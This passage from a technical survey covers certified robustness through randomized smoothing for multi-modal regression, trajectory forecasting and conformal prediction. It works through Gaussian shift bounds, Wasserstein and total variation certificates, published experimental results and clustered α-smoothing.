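The Gaussian shift bound applies to any event, including the event that the output lies in a given set. It therefore limits how far an attack can change the probability of any set of outputs. Yoon and colleagues do not state this consequence. Figueiredo and colleagues apply it to the probability of each mode, as one step in the guarantee for clustered α-smoothing.

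The set A can have any shape, whereas α-smoothing needs a convex accepted region. The user can therefore accept only outputs within 0.9 of either centre. A draw falls in this set with probability 99.7% on the original input and at least 98.9% after an attack with r/σ = 0.5. The certificate for the mean guaranteed an answer in the gap between the centres. Here, the probability of a value between −2 and 2 is 0.04% on the original input and is guaranteed to stay below about 0.25% under the same attack.

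A single number can summarise all these ranges. The total variation distance between the distributions before and after an attack is the largest change in the probability of any set. For a set with probability p, the largest possible drop is p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Writing t for Φ⁻¹(p), this is Φ(t) − Φ(t − r/σ), the area under the bell curve over an interval of width r/σ. The area is greatest when the interval is centred on zero, at t = r/(2σ), which gives

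total variation ≤ 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

This also follows from the shift bound, and it holds for outputs with any number of coordinates.

| r/σ | Probability of "turn" (initially 0.40) | Total variation at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 to 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.96 | 0.68 |

The separate ranges are more informative than the total variation bound. A bound of 0.20 alone would allow an attack to move a fifth of the probability into the gap. The range for the gap rules this out, because an outcome that was very rare before the attack must stay rare after it.

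Researchers had already used this kind of guarantee for classifiers that return a random label. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) defines the robustness of such a classifier by the distance between its output distributions, and points out that the definition depends on the choice of distance. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves that if attacks can move the distribution by a total variation distance of at most ε, they can raise the error rate by at most ε. At r/σ = 0.5, this bound is about 20 percentage points.

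Blum and colleagues proved a converse that holds for any type of noise. If the noise protects every possible classifier whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than some margin, then shifting the noise by any permitted attack must change its distribution by at most that margin in total variation.

In practice, the user has to estimate the probabilities from draws, which widens the certified ranges. If 4,000 of 10,000 draws predict "turn", the true probability is between about 0.384 and 0.416 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified range at r/σ = 0.5 grows from 0.23–0.60 to 0.21–0.61. With 400 of 1,000 draws, the certified range is about 0.19–0.65. The user must decide which outputs count as "turn" before counting these draws. Figueiredo and colleagues use one batch to define the regions and a fresh batch to measure their probabilities.

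### The Wasserstein bound

Yoon and colleagues measure robustness by the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability moves. They choose it because an attacker might try to distort any statistic of the forecast, such as the expected price of a stock option. If a statistic changes by at most 1 when the output changes by 1, an attack cannot change its expected value by more than the Wasserstein distance between the original and attacked forecasts.

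For single numbers, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. At each value y, G(y) is the probability of an event, so the shift bound limits how fast it can change. For a very small attack of length r, the change is at most about (r/σ)φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y))), where φ is the standard normal density. Adding up these changes over all y gives the theorem that Yoon and colleagues prove. As the attack shrinks to zero, the Wasserstein distance per unit of attack length is at most

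(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y))) dy.

For a single Gaussian mode, the integral is the mode's standard deviation, so the "wait" mode alone gives 0.3/σ. The two-mode example gives about 2.5/σ. Nearly all of the increase comes from the gap between the modes, which contributes about 2.3/σ. G stays at 0.4 there, where φ(Φ⁻¹(0.4)) is about 0.386, and the centres are 6 apart.

This large value reflects a real weakness. When a regressor's output jumps at a boundary, an attack towards that boundary transfers probability from one mode to the other at exactly the rate the bound allows. All of the transferred probability moves a distance of 6, so an attack that raises "turn" from 0.40 to 0.60 shifts the distribution by about 0.20 × 6 = 1.2.

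One limit of the theorem is that it gives a rate only for vanishingly small attacks, so it provides no certificate at r/σ = 0.5. Yoon and colleagues also prove that, for attacks of any size, the distance is at most a constant C times the attack length. But the C in their proof is proportional to the typical length of the noise vector, which grows with the number of past values. With 96 past values and outputs between −4 and 4, C is about 39/σ. The bound then allows an attack of 0.5σ to move the distribution by about 20, which is useless because no two outputs are more than 8 apart.

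Applying the full shift bound at every y, instead of its initial slope, gives a useful limit for larger attacks. Yoon and colleagues give the required lemma in their appendix but do not draw this conclusion. For the two-mode example at r/σ = 0.5, the limit on the Wasserstein distance, calculated numerically, is about 1.3.

The definition of robustness is also limited because it compares the forecasts for each future step separately. Suppose a model predicts two steps and gives equal probability to (−3, −3), where the car turns, and (3, 3), where it waits. If an attack changed these to (−3, 3) and (3, −3), each step would still be −3 or 3 with equal probability, so the distance at each step would be zero. But every path the model predicts would now switch between turning and waiting after the first step.

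The total variation bound rules this out, because it covers whole futures. The two distributions have no futures in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, and no attack of finite size can cause a change that large. The bound also gives a Wasserstein certificate. If no two possible futures are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most D(2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1). This is looser than bounding each step separately, but it also covers how the steps depend on each other.

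### Tests on time series

Yoon and colleagues tested their algorithm on DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts one step at a time and draws each value from a predicted distribution. An attacker altered the past values to push the forecast away from the truth. They measured the total absolute error as a fraction of the total of the true values, and averaged it over ten runs. The following errors are for road traffic, forecast 24 hours ahead, with noise of 0.5 relative to each value:

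| Relative size of attack | Base model | Smoothed | Trained on noise | Trained on noise and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.6 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| 1.4 | 0.561 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.464 |

Smoothing reduced the error under strong attacks but increased it when there was no attack. Training on noisy data often helped more. On a collection of daily series, with an attack of size 0.6, smoothing reduced the error from 0.247 to 0.209, while training on noise reduced it to 0.084, and smoothing the noise-trained model did not reduce it further. On electricity demand, where the smoothing noise was only 0.1, smoothing made almost no difference.

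These results do not show whether smoothing preserves the modes, because the error measure uses only a point forecast. A smoothed model that had merged two modes into one could score just as well. The attacks are also large compared with the noise. An attack of size 1.0 is twice the noise level, which can move a probability of 0.40 anywhere between 0.01 and 0.96. The measured improvement is therefore evidence about one attack method, and the certificate accounts for little of it.

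The same work contains a second algorithm, which does average outputs. It is designed for series that end with a misleading new observation. At each step of the forecast, it adds noise to the most recent values, averages the resulting predictions for the next step, and feeds this average back into the model. If the next value could be −3 or +3, the model continues from an average of 0.6, so every later step builds on a value to which the model assigns almost no probability. The method does make forecasts more consistent. When the last observation was a tenth of its true value, it reduced the change in the daily forecasts from 0.272 to 0.173. But the first algorithm is the better choice for users who need several modes.

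### An ambiguous definition for several series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to models that forecast several related series together. It addresses indirect attacks, which distort the forecast of one series by altering the history of others.

They describe the smoothed forecaster in three ways that do not agree. The first formula defines it as the expected output over the noise. The second defines its cumulative distribution function as the average of the distribution functions at noisy inputs, as Yoon and colleagues do. The algorithm averages the n draws. In the two-mode example, the averaged distribution function keeps both modes, while the algorithm returns a value near 0.6.

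The certificate applies only to the averaged distribution, not to an average of many draws. Under it, an attack δ can change the smoothed distribution function by at most √d‖δ‖/σ at any point, where d is the number of series. This bound cannot hold for an average of many draws, because that average is almost a fixed number. If an attack moves it from 0.60 to 0.61, the probability of a value below 0.605 drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, however small the attack.

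Even for the averaged distribution, the certificate is much weaker than it could be. With the ten series used in the experiments and r/σ = 0.5, it limits the change in a probability to 1.58, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. At the same r/σ, the total variation bound is 0.20 for any number of series.

Their experiments come closer to testing a distribution, because they score nine quantiles of the forecast, from 10% to 90%. The scores would make little sense for a single averaged answer, which suggests that the experiments kept the draws. The benefit varied greatly. The table gives the average quantile loss when an attacker could alter every series except those whose forecasts were the target, and lower is better:

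| Data and attack | No defence | Trained on noise | Smoothed | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, fixed attack | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Traffic, fixed attack | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Wikipedia page views, random attack | 0.846 | 0.514 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

The smoothed models had also been trained on noise, so the second column is the fair comparison. Smoothing clearly helped on the page views but gave no useful improvement on the other two. A quantile score could reveal a lost mode if the forecasts were multi-modal, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether they were.

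### Certifying one property of the distribution

More recent work has mostly returned to single answers. Zhang and Frank, for example, still replace the predictor with its average over the noise. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee for the whole distribution. It certifies that its predictions of where a pedestrian will walk stay within a distance s of the path the pedestrian actually took.

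They make 1,000 noisy copies of the recorded movements and draw 1,000 predictions for each. A copy counts as safe if they can conclude with high confidence that at least 99% of its predictions are within s of the true path. If the share of safe copies is at least p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Within this radius, most noisy copies remain safe.

The following radii are for one pedestrian, with noise of 0.3 m and distance measured as the average over the predicted path:

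| Model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

At this noise level, 1,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.73 m. AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate at 2 m, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty at small distances to multi-modal predictions.

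That difficulty comes from the choice of property. A model that correctly predicts two possible routes will always place some of its predictions far from the one the pedestrian took. At the junction, s would have to be more than 6 for the region to include both modes, and a region that large would also include the gap between them. The test also requires the true path, so it can be used to evaluate a model on recorded data but not to certify predictions while a car is driving. Certified ranges for the probability of each mode avoid both problems because they use only the model's outputs.

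### The price of keeping everything

Larger certified radii require more noise, which blurs the modes. Suppose the output rises steadily with the input, so that the noise alone produces the spread of 0.3 within each mode. Five times as much noise gives five times the radius for the same certified range, but it also increases the spread within each mode to 1.5. Even if the modes keep their probabilities, about a quarter of the draws then fall between −2 and 2, partly filling the gap between the modes even though no outputs were averaged. The increase in error on unattacked traffic data, from 0.183 to 0.229, is a measured example of how noise can reduce accuracy.

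The smoothed distribution also keeps outliers. If the base model returns an absurd value of 1,000 in 1% of noisy runs, so does the smoothed model, and an attack with r/σ = 0.5 can raise this to 3.4%. These outliers would also add about 27/σ to the Wasserstein bound, more than ten times the contribution of the two modes. A median or trimmed mean would discard them. Figueiredo and colleagues trim each cluster to remove outliers, but they use the untrimmed noisy distribution as the reference when measuring how much a smoothing method distorts the predictions. Keeping rare outputs is safer when they may be real, as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

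An attacker can still change which mode is more probable, so a user who picks the most probable mode is taking a majority vote, which has a certified radius of 0.253σ.

The certificate is much more useful to a user who can assign a loss to each outcome. Suppose an automated car can drive on or wait. Driving on has a loss of 100 if the other driver turns and 0 otherwise, while waiting always has a loss of 10. The car should drive on only if the probability of a turn is below 0.1. The predicted probability is 0.40, and an attack must be longer than 1.03σ to bring it below 0.1. The decision to wait is thus certified at a radius four times that of the vote, although at that radius the certificate cannot establish which manoeuvre is more likely. The advantage depends on how far the predicted probability is from the threshold. If it were 0.12, an attack of length 0.11σ could be enough to make the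 car drive on.

Many systems cannot use a distribution in this way. A drone's motors, for example, need one command at a time. The drone could draw each command at random from the distribution, and each would almost certainly be plausible, but consecutive draws might send it left, then right, then left again in front of the same obstacle.

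## Can one guarantee cover several candidate answers or a set of answers?

A single answer keeps at most one mode, and a full distribution keeps them all but can be hard to act on. A model can instead return a short list of candidates, such as one path for "turn" and one for "wait", or a set of outputs that probably contains the true one. Researchers have certified such lists for forecasts of where pedestrians will walk. To certify sets, they have combined smoothing with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on known examples to calculate how large a set must be.

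### Certifying the best of several paths

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) smooths models that forecast a pedestrian's next twelve positions from the last nine, using Trajnet++, a benchmark of recordings from crowded places. The procedure makes 100 noisy copies of the recorded path, passes each through a denoiser and the forecasting model, and takes the mean or median of each coordinate. The certificate is a box around each future position. The median gave much smaller boxes than the mean, so the paper uses it in its other tests.

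One of the models, EqMotion, can propose 20 paths for each input. For each of 100 noisy copies of the input, the 2024 procedure keeps only the path closest to the one the pedestrian actually took, then combines these 100 paths.

The certificates cover changes to the recorded path of up to 0.1 m in total length, such as moving all nine positions by 3.3 cm each. The table gives the results for the final position, 4.8 seconds ahead. The half-width is half the diagonal of the certified box, and the worst-case error is the distance from the true position to the farthest point of the box.

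| Smoothed EqMotion | Final displacement error | Certified half-width | Certified worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 2.07 m |
| Best of 20 paths (2024 version) | 0.39 m | 0.51 m | not reported |
| Best of 20 paths (2025 version) | 0.39 m | 0.64 m | 1.38 m |

The 2024 procedure can evaluate a model on recorded data, but it cannot make forecasts, because it picks the candidate closest to the path the driver actually took. Suppose the model at the junction always proposes both −3 and +3. If the driver later waits, the procedure keeps +3 from every noisy copy and returns +3. If the driver turns, it returns −3 for the same input and model. The certificate is still valid, because once the outcome is known, "take the closest candidate" is a fixed rule that can count as part of the base model. The certificate limits how far an attack can move the best candidate, but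 it does not identify which candidate is best.

A low best-of-20 error is also weak evidence of a good forecast. A model could ignore its input and always propose 20 values spaced 1 apart, from −9.5 to 9.5. One of them would be within 0.5 of any outcome between −10 and 10, and because these values never change, the certified half-width would be zero. The measure can also hide large changes in the model's probabilities. If a model draws its 20 candidates at random and "turn" has probability 0.4, at least one candidate is almost certain to be a turn. If an attack lowers the probability of "turn" to 0.23, the chance of getting at least one is still 99.5%.

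### What the published version changed

In the version published in 2025, Bahari and colleagues certify all 20 paths separately. They combine the first path from every noisy copy, then the second path from every copy, and so on. This produces 20 smoothed paths, each with its own boxes, which the user can compute without knowing the true future path. They use the true path only for scoring, when they select the candidate with the smallest certified worst-case error.

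This version can therefore run as a predictor, but the figures in the table are only for the selected candidate. The selected candidate tends to have a small box, and the other 19 boxes may be much larger. The half-width rose from 0.51 m to 0.64 m, probably because the earlier procedure pulled all the kept paths towards the same true path, which made them more alike.

The method also depends on each position in the list having a stable meaning. Bahari and colleagues rely on each of EqMotion's 20 outputs representing a particular behaviour. A predictor that draws its candidates at random has no such order. In the two-mode example, each candidate would be "turn" 40% of the time and "wait" 60%. With enough noisy copies, all the medians would settle near 2.71, and "turn" would disappear from the list. Chiang and colleagues had to sort the boxes from their object detector for a similar reason.

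Smoothing added little time here because the noisy copies can run in parallel. A forecast took 0.1 seconds with 100 copies and 0.07 seconds without smoothing. The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a test with one path per input. An attack of length 0.1 raised the original model's average error from 1.12 m to 1.73 m, while the smoothed model's certified worst-case error was 1.87 m. A stronger attack might raise the original model's error above 1.87 m.

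The boxes are still wide for such small attacks. With one path, another pedestrian was inside the certified box in 57% of cases, while the forecasts led to collisions in only 10.6%. The algorithm takes its quantiles directly from the 100 outputs, with no stated margin for sampling error, so the boxes are estimates, and the true limits may be wider.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts with a trained model and a calibration set, which contains examples with known answers not used in training. A score s(x, y) measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for input x. In regression, the score could be the distance between y and the predicted value.

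To build sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time from 999 calibration examples, the user computes the score of each example's true answer, sorts the scores, and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold Q. For a new input, the prediction set is

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ Q}.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The probability that this score is at most Q, called the coverage, is therefore at least 90%. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model has large errors and so produces large sets.

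An attack breaks conformal prediction's coverage guarantee because the altered input no longer comes from the same source as the calibration data. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the coverage of its prediction sets fell from the intended 90% to about 30%.

### Smoothing the score

To restore the coverage, Gendler and colleagues smooth the score and leave the model's answers alone. They require scores between 0 and 1, average the score of each possible answer over noisy copies of the input, and apply Φ⁻¹:

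S(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(E[s(x + ε, y)]).

The bound for the mean of bounded outputs also applies to S, so an attack of length r can change S by at most r/σ. The user computes the threshold Q from smoothed scores on clean calibration data and raises it to Q + r/σ. If the set for the clean input contained the true answer, that answer's score was at most Q. After the attack, the score is at most Q + r/σ, so the larger set still contains the true answer. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or more.

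Suppose the original threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.6. With r/σ = 0.5, the raised threshold corresponds to 0.77, so the set also includes every answer with an average score between 0.6 and 0.77.

This proof assumes exact averages, but users must estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, added the missing margins for sampling error, which made the sets much larger. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, tested the corrected method on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 noisy copies and attacks of length up to 0.03. The method returned all ten labels for every image, which guarantees coverage but is useless. Yan and colleagues also adjusted the scores, which reduced the average to 8.4 labels.

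*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the whole distribution of scores under noise, which gives smaller sets than using only their average. Like earlier methods, it needs about 10,000 noisy copies to work well. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses a quantile of the scores and gives sets of the same size with about 200 copies.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a single noisy copy. "The set contains the true answer" is an event, so the Gaussian shift bound applies to its probability directly. If coverage is 90% on noisy but unattacked inputs, an attack can lower it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ) at worst. To keep 90% under attack, the user calibrates for a higher coverage,

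Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ),

which is 96.3% at r/σ = 0.5.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the sets contained 3.7 labels on average at radius 0.25 and 5.3 at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75 they contained all ten. That radius requires 99.7% calibration coverage, which takes at least about 370 calibration examples, but the experiment used about 200, so more calibration data should help. With a large model, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under 3 minutes. The quantile method with 128 copies took nearly 6 hours and gave sets of similar size.

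The set depends on one random draw of noise, so it can change noticeably if the user runs the method again. The coverage guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the noise in advance, since an attack designed for a particular draw can break it.

Zargarbashi and colleagues later used a related calibration in their 2026 check, which approves a classifier's predictions with one run. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes the score from features that the permitted attacks cannot change, so it doesn't need to bound the effect of an attack. This gives an exact guarantee where such features exist.

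### When a set can keep several modes

The shape of a conformal set depends on the score. Suppose the true outcomes follow the two-mode example for every input. If the score is the distance from the mean, 0.6, the 90% set is the interval from −3.20 to 4.40, most of which is the gap between the modes. If the score is the distance to the nearer of two predicted centres, −3 and +3, the 90% set consists of two intervals:

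−3.49 to −2.51 and 2.51 to 3.49.

Both sets have the same coverage, but the second is about a quarter as long in total and excludes the gap. A score that is low where the model predicts high probability density also gives separate intervals.

These intervals can stay narrow after the correction for attacks. If the noise leaves the predicted centres in place, the one-copy method widens each interval from 0.49 to 0.62 on either side of its centre at r/σ = 0.5, and to only 1.04 at r/σ = 2. The certificate for the median, by contrast, spans both modes once r/σ exceeds 0.253. Changes in the probabilities of the modes do not affect the conformal set as long as both centres remain in it.

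Averaging the score, like smoothing the whole distribution, never averages the outputs, so it can also keep modes apart when the base model returns a single value that jumps under noise. For each noisy copy of the input, let the score of a candidate y be 0 if y is within 0.9 of the model's output and 1 otherwise. If the model returns about +3 for 60% of the copies and about −3 for 40%, the average score is about 0.4 at +3, 0.6 at −3 and 1 in the middle of the gap. A threshold of 0.6 or 0.77 includes both modes and excludes the gap.

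A set made of separate intervals can still miss a mode. If "turn" has a probability of 5%, a 90% set that uses the density score will contain only "wait". The rare mode may be the dangerous one, so a safety-critical system would need higher coverage or a score that keeps every predicted centre.

### Evidence from regression

Most experiments with smoothed conformal methods involve classification. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their proof also covers regression, but their main experiments are on image classification and on marking the parts of a street scene that may contain a car or pedestrian. In the street scenes, protection against attacks of length 0.06 enlarged the average area marked for pedestrians from 19% to 25% of the image. The marked area can have several separate pieces, but the task is still to classify pixels.

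Jeary and colleagues did test regression, using network verification in place of smoothing. A verifier computes limits on a network's output over every permitted change to the input, and the method widens the prediction set accordingly. The task was to predict the total reward that simulated agents would collect over five steps, given their starting positions. The table shows the results when an attack could change each input coordinate by up to 0.04:

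| Simulated task | Ordinary sets: coverage | Ordinary sets: length | Robust sets: coverage | Robust sets: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal while avoiding an opponent | 74.5% | 0.490 | 96.6% | 0.806 |
| Spreading out over landmarks | 76.8% | 0.612 | 97.7% | 1.054 |
| Pushing an agent away from a landmark | 84.1% | 0.652 | 92.4% | 0.795 |

The robust sets kept their coverage above 90% but were 22% to 72% longer. The attack took only one step in the most damaging direction, so a stronger attack might have reduced the ordinary sets' coverage further. Verification is also practical only for small and medium-sized networks.

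The method always returns one interval between a low and a high quantile, so the experiment does not test whether a set can preserve separate modes. In the two-mode example, the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile runs from −3.35 to 3.41 and includes the whole gap between the modes. A smoothed set with separate intervals is possible in theory, but these experiments do not show how large it would be in practice.

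### Stability and coverage

A smoothing certificate limits how much the model's output can change when one particular input is perturbed, regardless of the true outcome. A robust conformal set instead comes with a guaranteed probability of containing the true outcome, but that probability is an average over inputs.

A regressor that always returns 100 has a perfect certificate, even if the true values are near 3. A conformal set around 100 would have to extend nearly 100 to either side to cover those values, so the error would be visible in its size. Coverage alone can be just as uninformative, because a rule that returns every possible output for a random 90% of inputs and an empty set for the rest has exactly 90% coverage.

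Average coverage can also hide failures where they matter most. If 10% of a car's inputs come from junctions, coverage of 45% at junctions and 95% elsewhere still gives 90% overall. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait for a junction. The guarantee also depends on calibration data that resemble the clean inputs the car will encounter, so it may fail in a new city, whereas a smoothing certificate doesn't need such data.

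A conformal set also does not prevent an attack from changing the prediction at a particular junction. The guarantee requires only that enough sets across all inputs still contain the true path, so the attacked set may contain different paths from the original one. A set that includes both "turn" and "wait" gives no probability for either, so a car that should drive on only if the probability of a turn is below 0.1 cannot decide from the set alone.

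## How does smoothing each cluster separately work, and what does it guarantee?

The mean loses modes because it combines "turn" outputs with "wait" outputs. Clustered α-smoothing, a method from Figueiredo and colleagues, avoids this by sorting the noisy outputs into clusters, averaging within each cluster, and returning one of the averages at random. The user still gets a single answer, and each mode keeps its chance of being that answer. The method also trims outliers, unlike smoothing the whole distribution.

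### From noisy outputs to one answer

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the base model on a large batch of noisy copies of the input.
2. Group the outputs with any clustering algorithm.
3. Draw a box around most of each cluster, for example 90% of its outputs. A box has one interval per output coordinate, and no two boxes may overlap.
4. Divide the whole output space into cells, one for each box. Every possible output belongs to the cell of its nearest box.
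5. Run the base model on N new noisy copies and sort these outputs into the cells.
6. In each cell, discard the fraction α of lowest and of highest values in each coordinate, and average the rest.
7. Return one of these averages at random, with probability equal to its cell's share of the N outputs.

The algorithm only has to measure how far an output is from each box. It doesn't need the exact boundaries of the cells, which are impractical to compute when the output has many coordinates.

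In the two-mode example, boxes that hold 90% of each mode run from −3.49 to −2.51 and from 2.51 to 3.49, and the boundary between the cells is at zero. If 12 of 30 runs predict "turn" and 18 predict "wait", the trimmed means are close to −3 and 3, and the smoothed model returns the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Ordinary α-smoothing with α = 0.4 gives an answer between the modes 40% of the time, while clustered α-smoothing almost never does.

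The last step is equivalent to picking one of the N runs at random and returning the trimmed mean of its cell. Over repeated use, the probability of a "wait" answer equals the probability that a single noisy run predicts "wait", whatever N is. A mode with probability 5% has no runs in about 21% of batches of 30, but its average share across all batches is still 5%. Rare modes get little protection from outliers, because with α = 0.2, trimming starts only when a cell contains five runs.

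Smoothing narrows each mode. The average of 18 "wait" outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.3 for a single output. A user who treats the spread of the smoothed outputs as the uncertainty about where the car will be would be overconfident.

If there is only one cell, it contains every output, so there is no random choice to make. The method is then ordinary α-smoothing, which tends to mix modes.

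Two defences for language models also use clusters, but keep only the largest one. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's answers to noisy images or audio into two groups and returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger group, without a certificate. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) clusters reworded prompts instead of answers and keeps the largest cluster. It then puts the vote shares within that cluster into a bound proved for shares among all the prompts. Khilji and colleagues showed for Gaussian noise that this kind of substitution can certify too large a radius.

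### What the theorem counts

The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output falls in one of the boxes, which Figueiredo and colleagues collectively call the coverage region. The bound holds for every attack of length at most r.

For each cell, let v be the probability that a noisy output falls in the cell, and b the probability that it falls in the cell's box. An attack changes these to v′ and b′. The shift bound limits both changes:

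Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ) ≤ v′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + r/σ)

b′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ).

The N runs are independent, so the number that land in the cell, s, follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability v′. Given s, the smoothed model chooses this cell with probability s/N.

The cell's trimmed mean must be inside the box if trimming removes every value outside the box. As in α-smoothing, this happens when at most αs (rounded down) of the s runs miss the box. Each run in the cell hits the box with probability b′/v′, so a second binomial distribution gives the probability that few enough miss. If more miss, the proof counts the answer as a failure.

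Putting these parts together, one cell contributes

Σ (from s = 1 to N) (s/N) × P(s runs land in the cell) × P(at most αs of them miss the box).

The boxes don't overlap, so the contributions of the cells add up. The attacker's effect on the cell probabilities is unknown, so the theorem takes the lowest total over all attacked probabilities v′ that stay within their limits and sum to 1. The user may also leave some boxes out of the sum and certify only the rest.

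Rekavandi and colleagues' guarantee for α-smoothing applies to each output coordinate separately. Here, a run counts as a hit only if all its coordinates are inside the box, so the guarantee covers the whole output at once.

If b′/v′ is 0.9, meaning 90% of a cell's outputs are in its box, putting 0.9 directly into the shift bound is unsafe, because an attack can also change which outputs reach the cell. The same shortcut is unsafe for classifiers that discard some noisy copies. Khilji and colleagues proved that vote shares among the remaining copies cannot guarantee any positive radius on their own, because for any such share there is a system whose answer changes after an arbitrarily small shift. Figueiredo and colleagues avoid the error by bounding b′ and v′ separately.

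### Why the guarantee weakens quickly

Separate bounds are safe, but they give up a lot. Take the "wait" cell, with v = 0.6 and b = 0.54, so that 90% of its outputs are in the box. For an attack with r/σ = 0.25,

b′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.54) − 0.25) ≈ 0.441

v′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) + 0.25) ≈ 0.693.

In the worst case, the share of the cell's outputs that hit the box is 0.441/0.693, or about 0.64. Trimming with α = 0.2 can handle a share of misses up to 0.2, so the share of hits should be at least 0.8. At 0.64, most batches contain too many misses for the answer to count as a success in the proof.

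When there is only one cell, v and v′ are both 1. A box that holds 90% of all outputs then keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.25), or about 0.85, which is still enough for α = 0.2.

The theorem's figure of 0.64 is lower than any attack can achieve. It combines an attack that drives outputs out of the box as far as possible with one that drives outputs into the cell as far as possible, and no attack can do both, because the box makes up most of the cell. The rest of the cell starts with a probability of 0.06, and the shift bound allows this to grow to at most 0.096. The share in the box is therefore at least 0.441/(0.441 + 0.096), or about 0.82. This sharper limit needs only one more estimated probability per cell. The following table shows how the worst-case share changes with the size of the attack:

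| r/σ | Single cell | "Wait" cell, theorem | "Wait" cell, sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Trimming cannot reliably remove the misses once the share of hits is below 0.5, because α must be below one half. By the theorem's figures, the "wait" cell reaches this point at r/σ of about 0.42 and the less probable "turn" cell at about 0.29. Some weakening is unavoidable, because the sharper limit also falls faster than the limit for a single cell, but most of the difference at r/σ = 0.25 comes from how the theorem combines its bounds. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest less conservative bounds as future research.

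The effect on the complete certificate is large. With two cells, 30 runs and α = 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the smoothed output falls in one of the two boxes with probability 0.91 on the unaltered input, but only about 0.25 at r/σ = 0.25. More trimming helps. The next table compares α = 0.4 with a single noisy run of the base model, which hits one of the boxes 90% of the time on the unaltered input:

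| r/σ | Single noisy run | Clustered α-smoothing (30 runs, α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Smoothing improves the guarantee for small attacks but weakens it at r/σ = 0.25, although the smoothed model itself is probably no less robust there. If an attack changes only how often the model predicts "turn" and "wait", the two trimmed means stay near −3 and 3, and the output is almost certain to be in a box. With the sharper limit, the same calculation would give a guarantee above 0.9 at r/σ = 0.25.

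More runs help only if α is large enough. With α = 0.4 and very many runs, the certified probability at r/σ = 0.25 falls to about 0.50, because the "turn" cell's share can drop to 0.54, and in that worst case the cell contributes nothing. With α above 0.46, the certified probability rises towards 1.

### Calculating the minimum

The lowest total over the cell probabilities is easy to find with two cells, because one probability determines the other and the user can try closely spaced values. With more cells, the search is much larger and not convex, so an algorithm that always moves downhill can stop at a total that is not the lowest. Using a total that is too high would make the certificate invalid.

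Figueiredo and colleagues replace the search with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly. For each cell, they choose a grid of probabilities between the lower and upper limits and calculate the cell's contribution at each grid point. The program can use any weighted average of grid points, as long as the resulting cell probabilities sum to 1. Allowing averages can only lower the minimum, so it doesn't invalidate the lower bound. The contribution could still dip between grid points, so they subtract a correction based on how steep it can be.

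The correction shrinks as the grid gets finer, but the formula for it is conservative. In the two-mode example at r/σ = 0.25, keeping the correction below 0.01 takes about 34,000 grid points per cell. This is feasible because the program never runs the base model.

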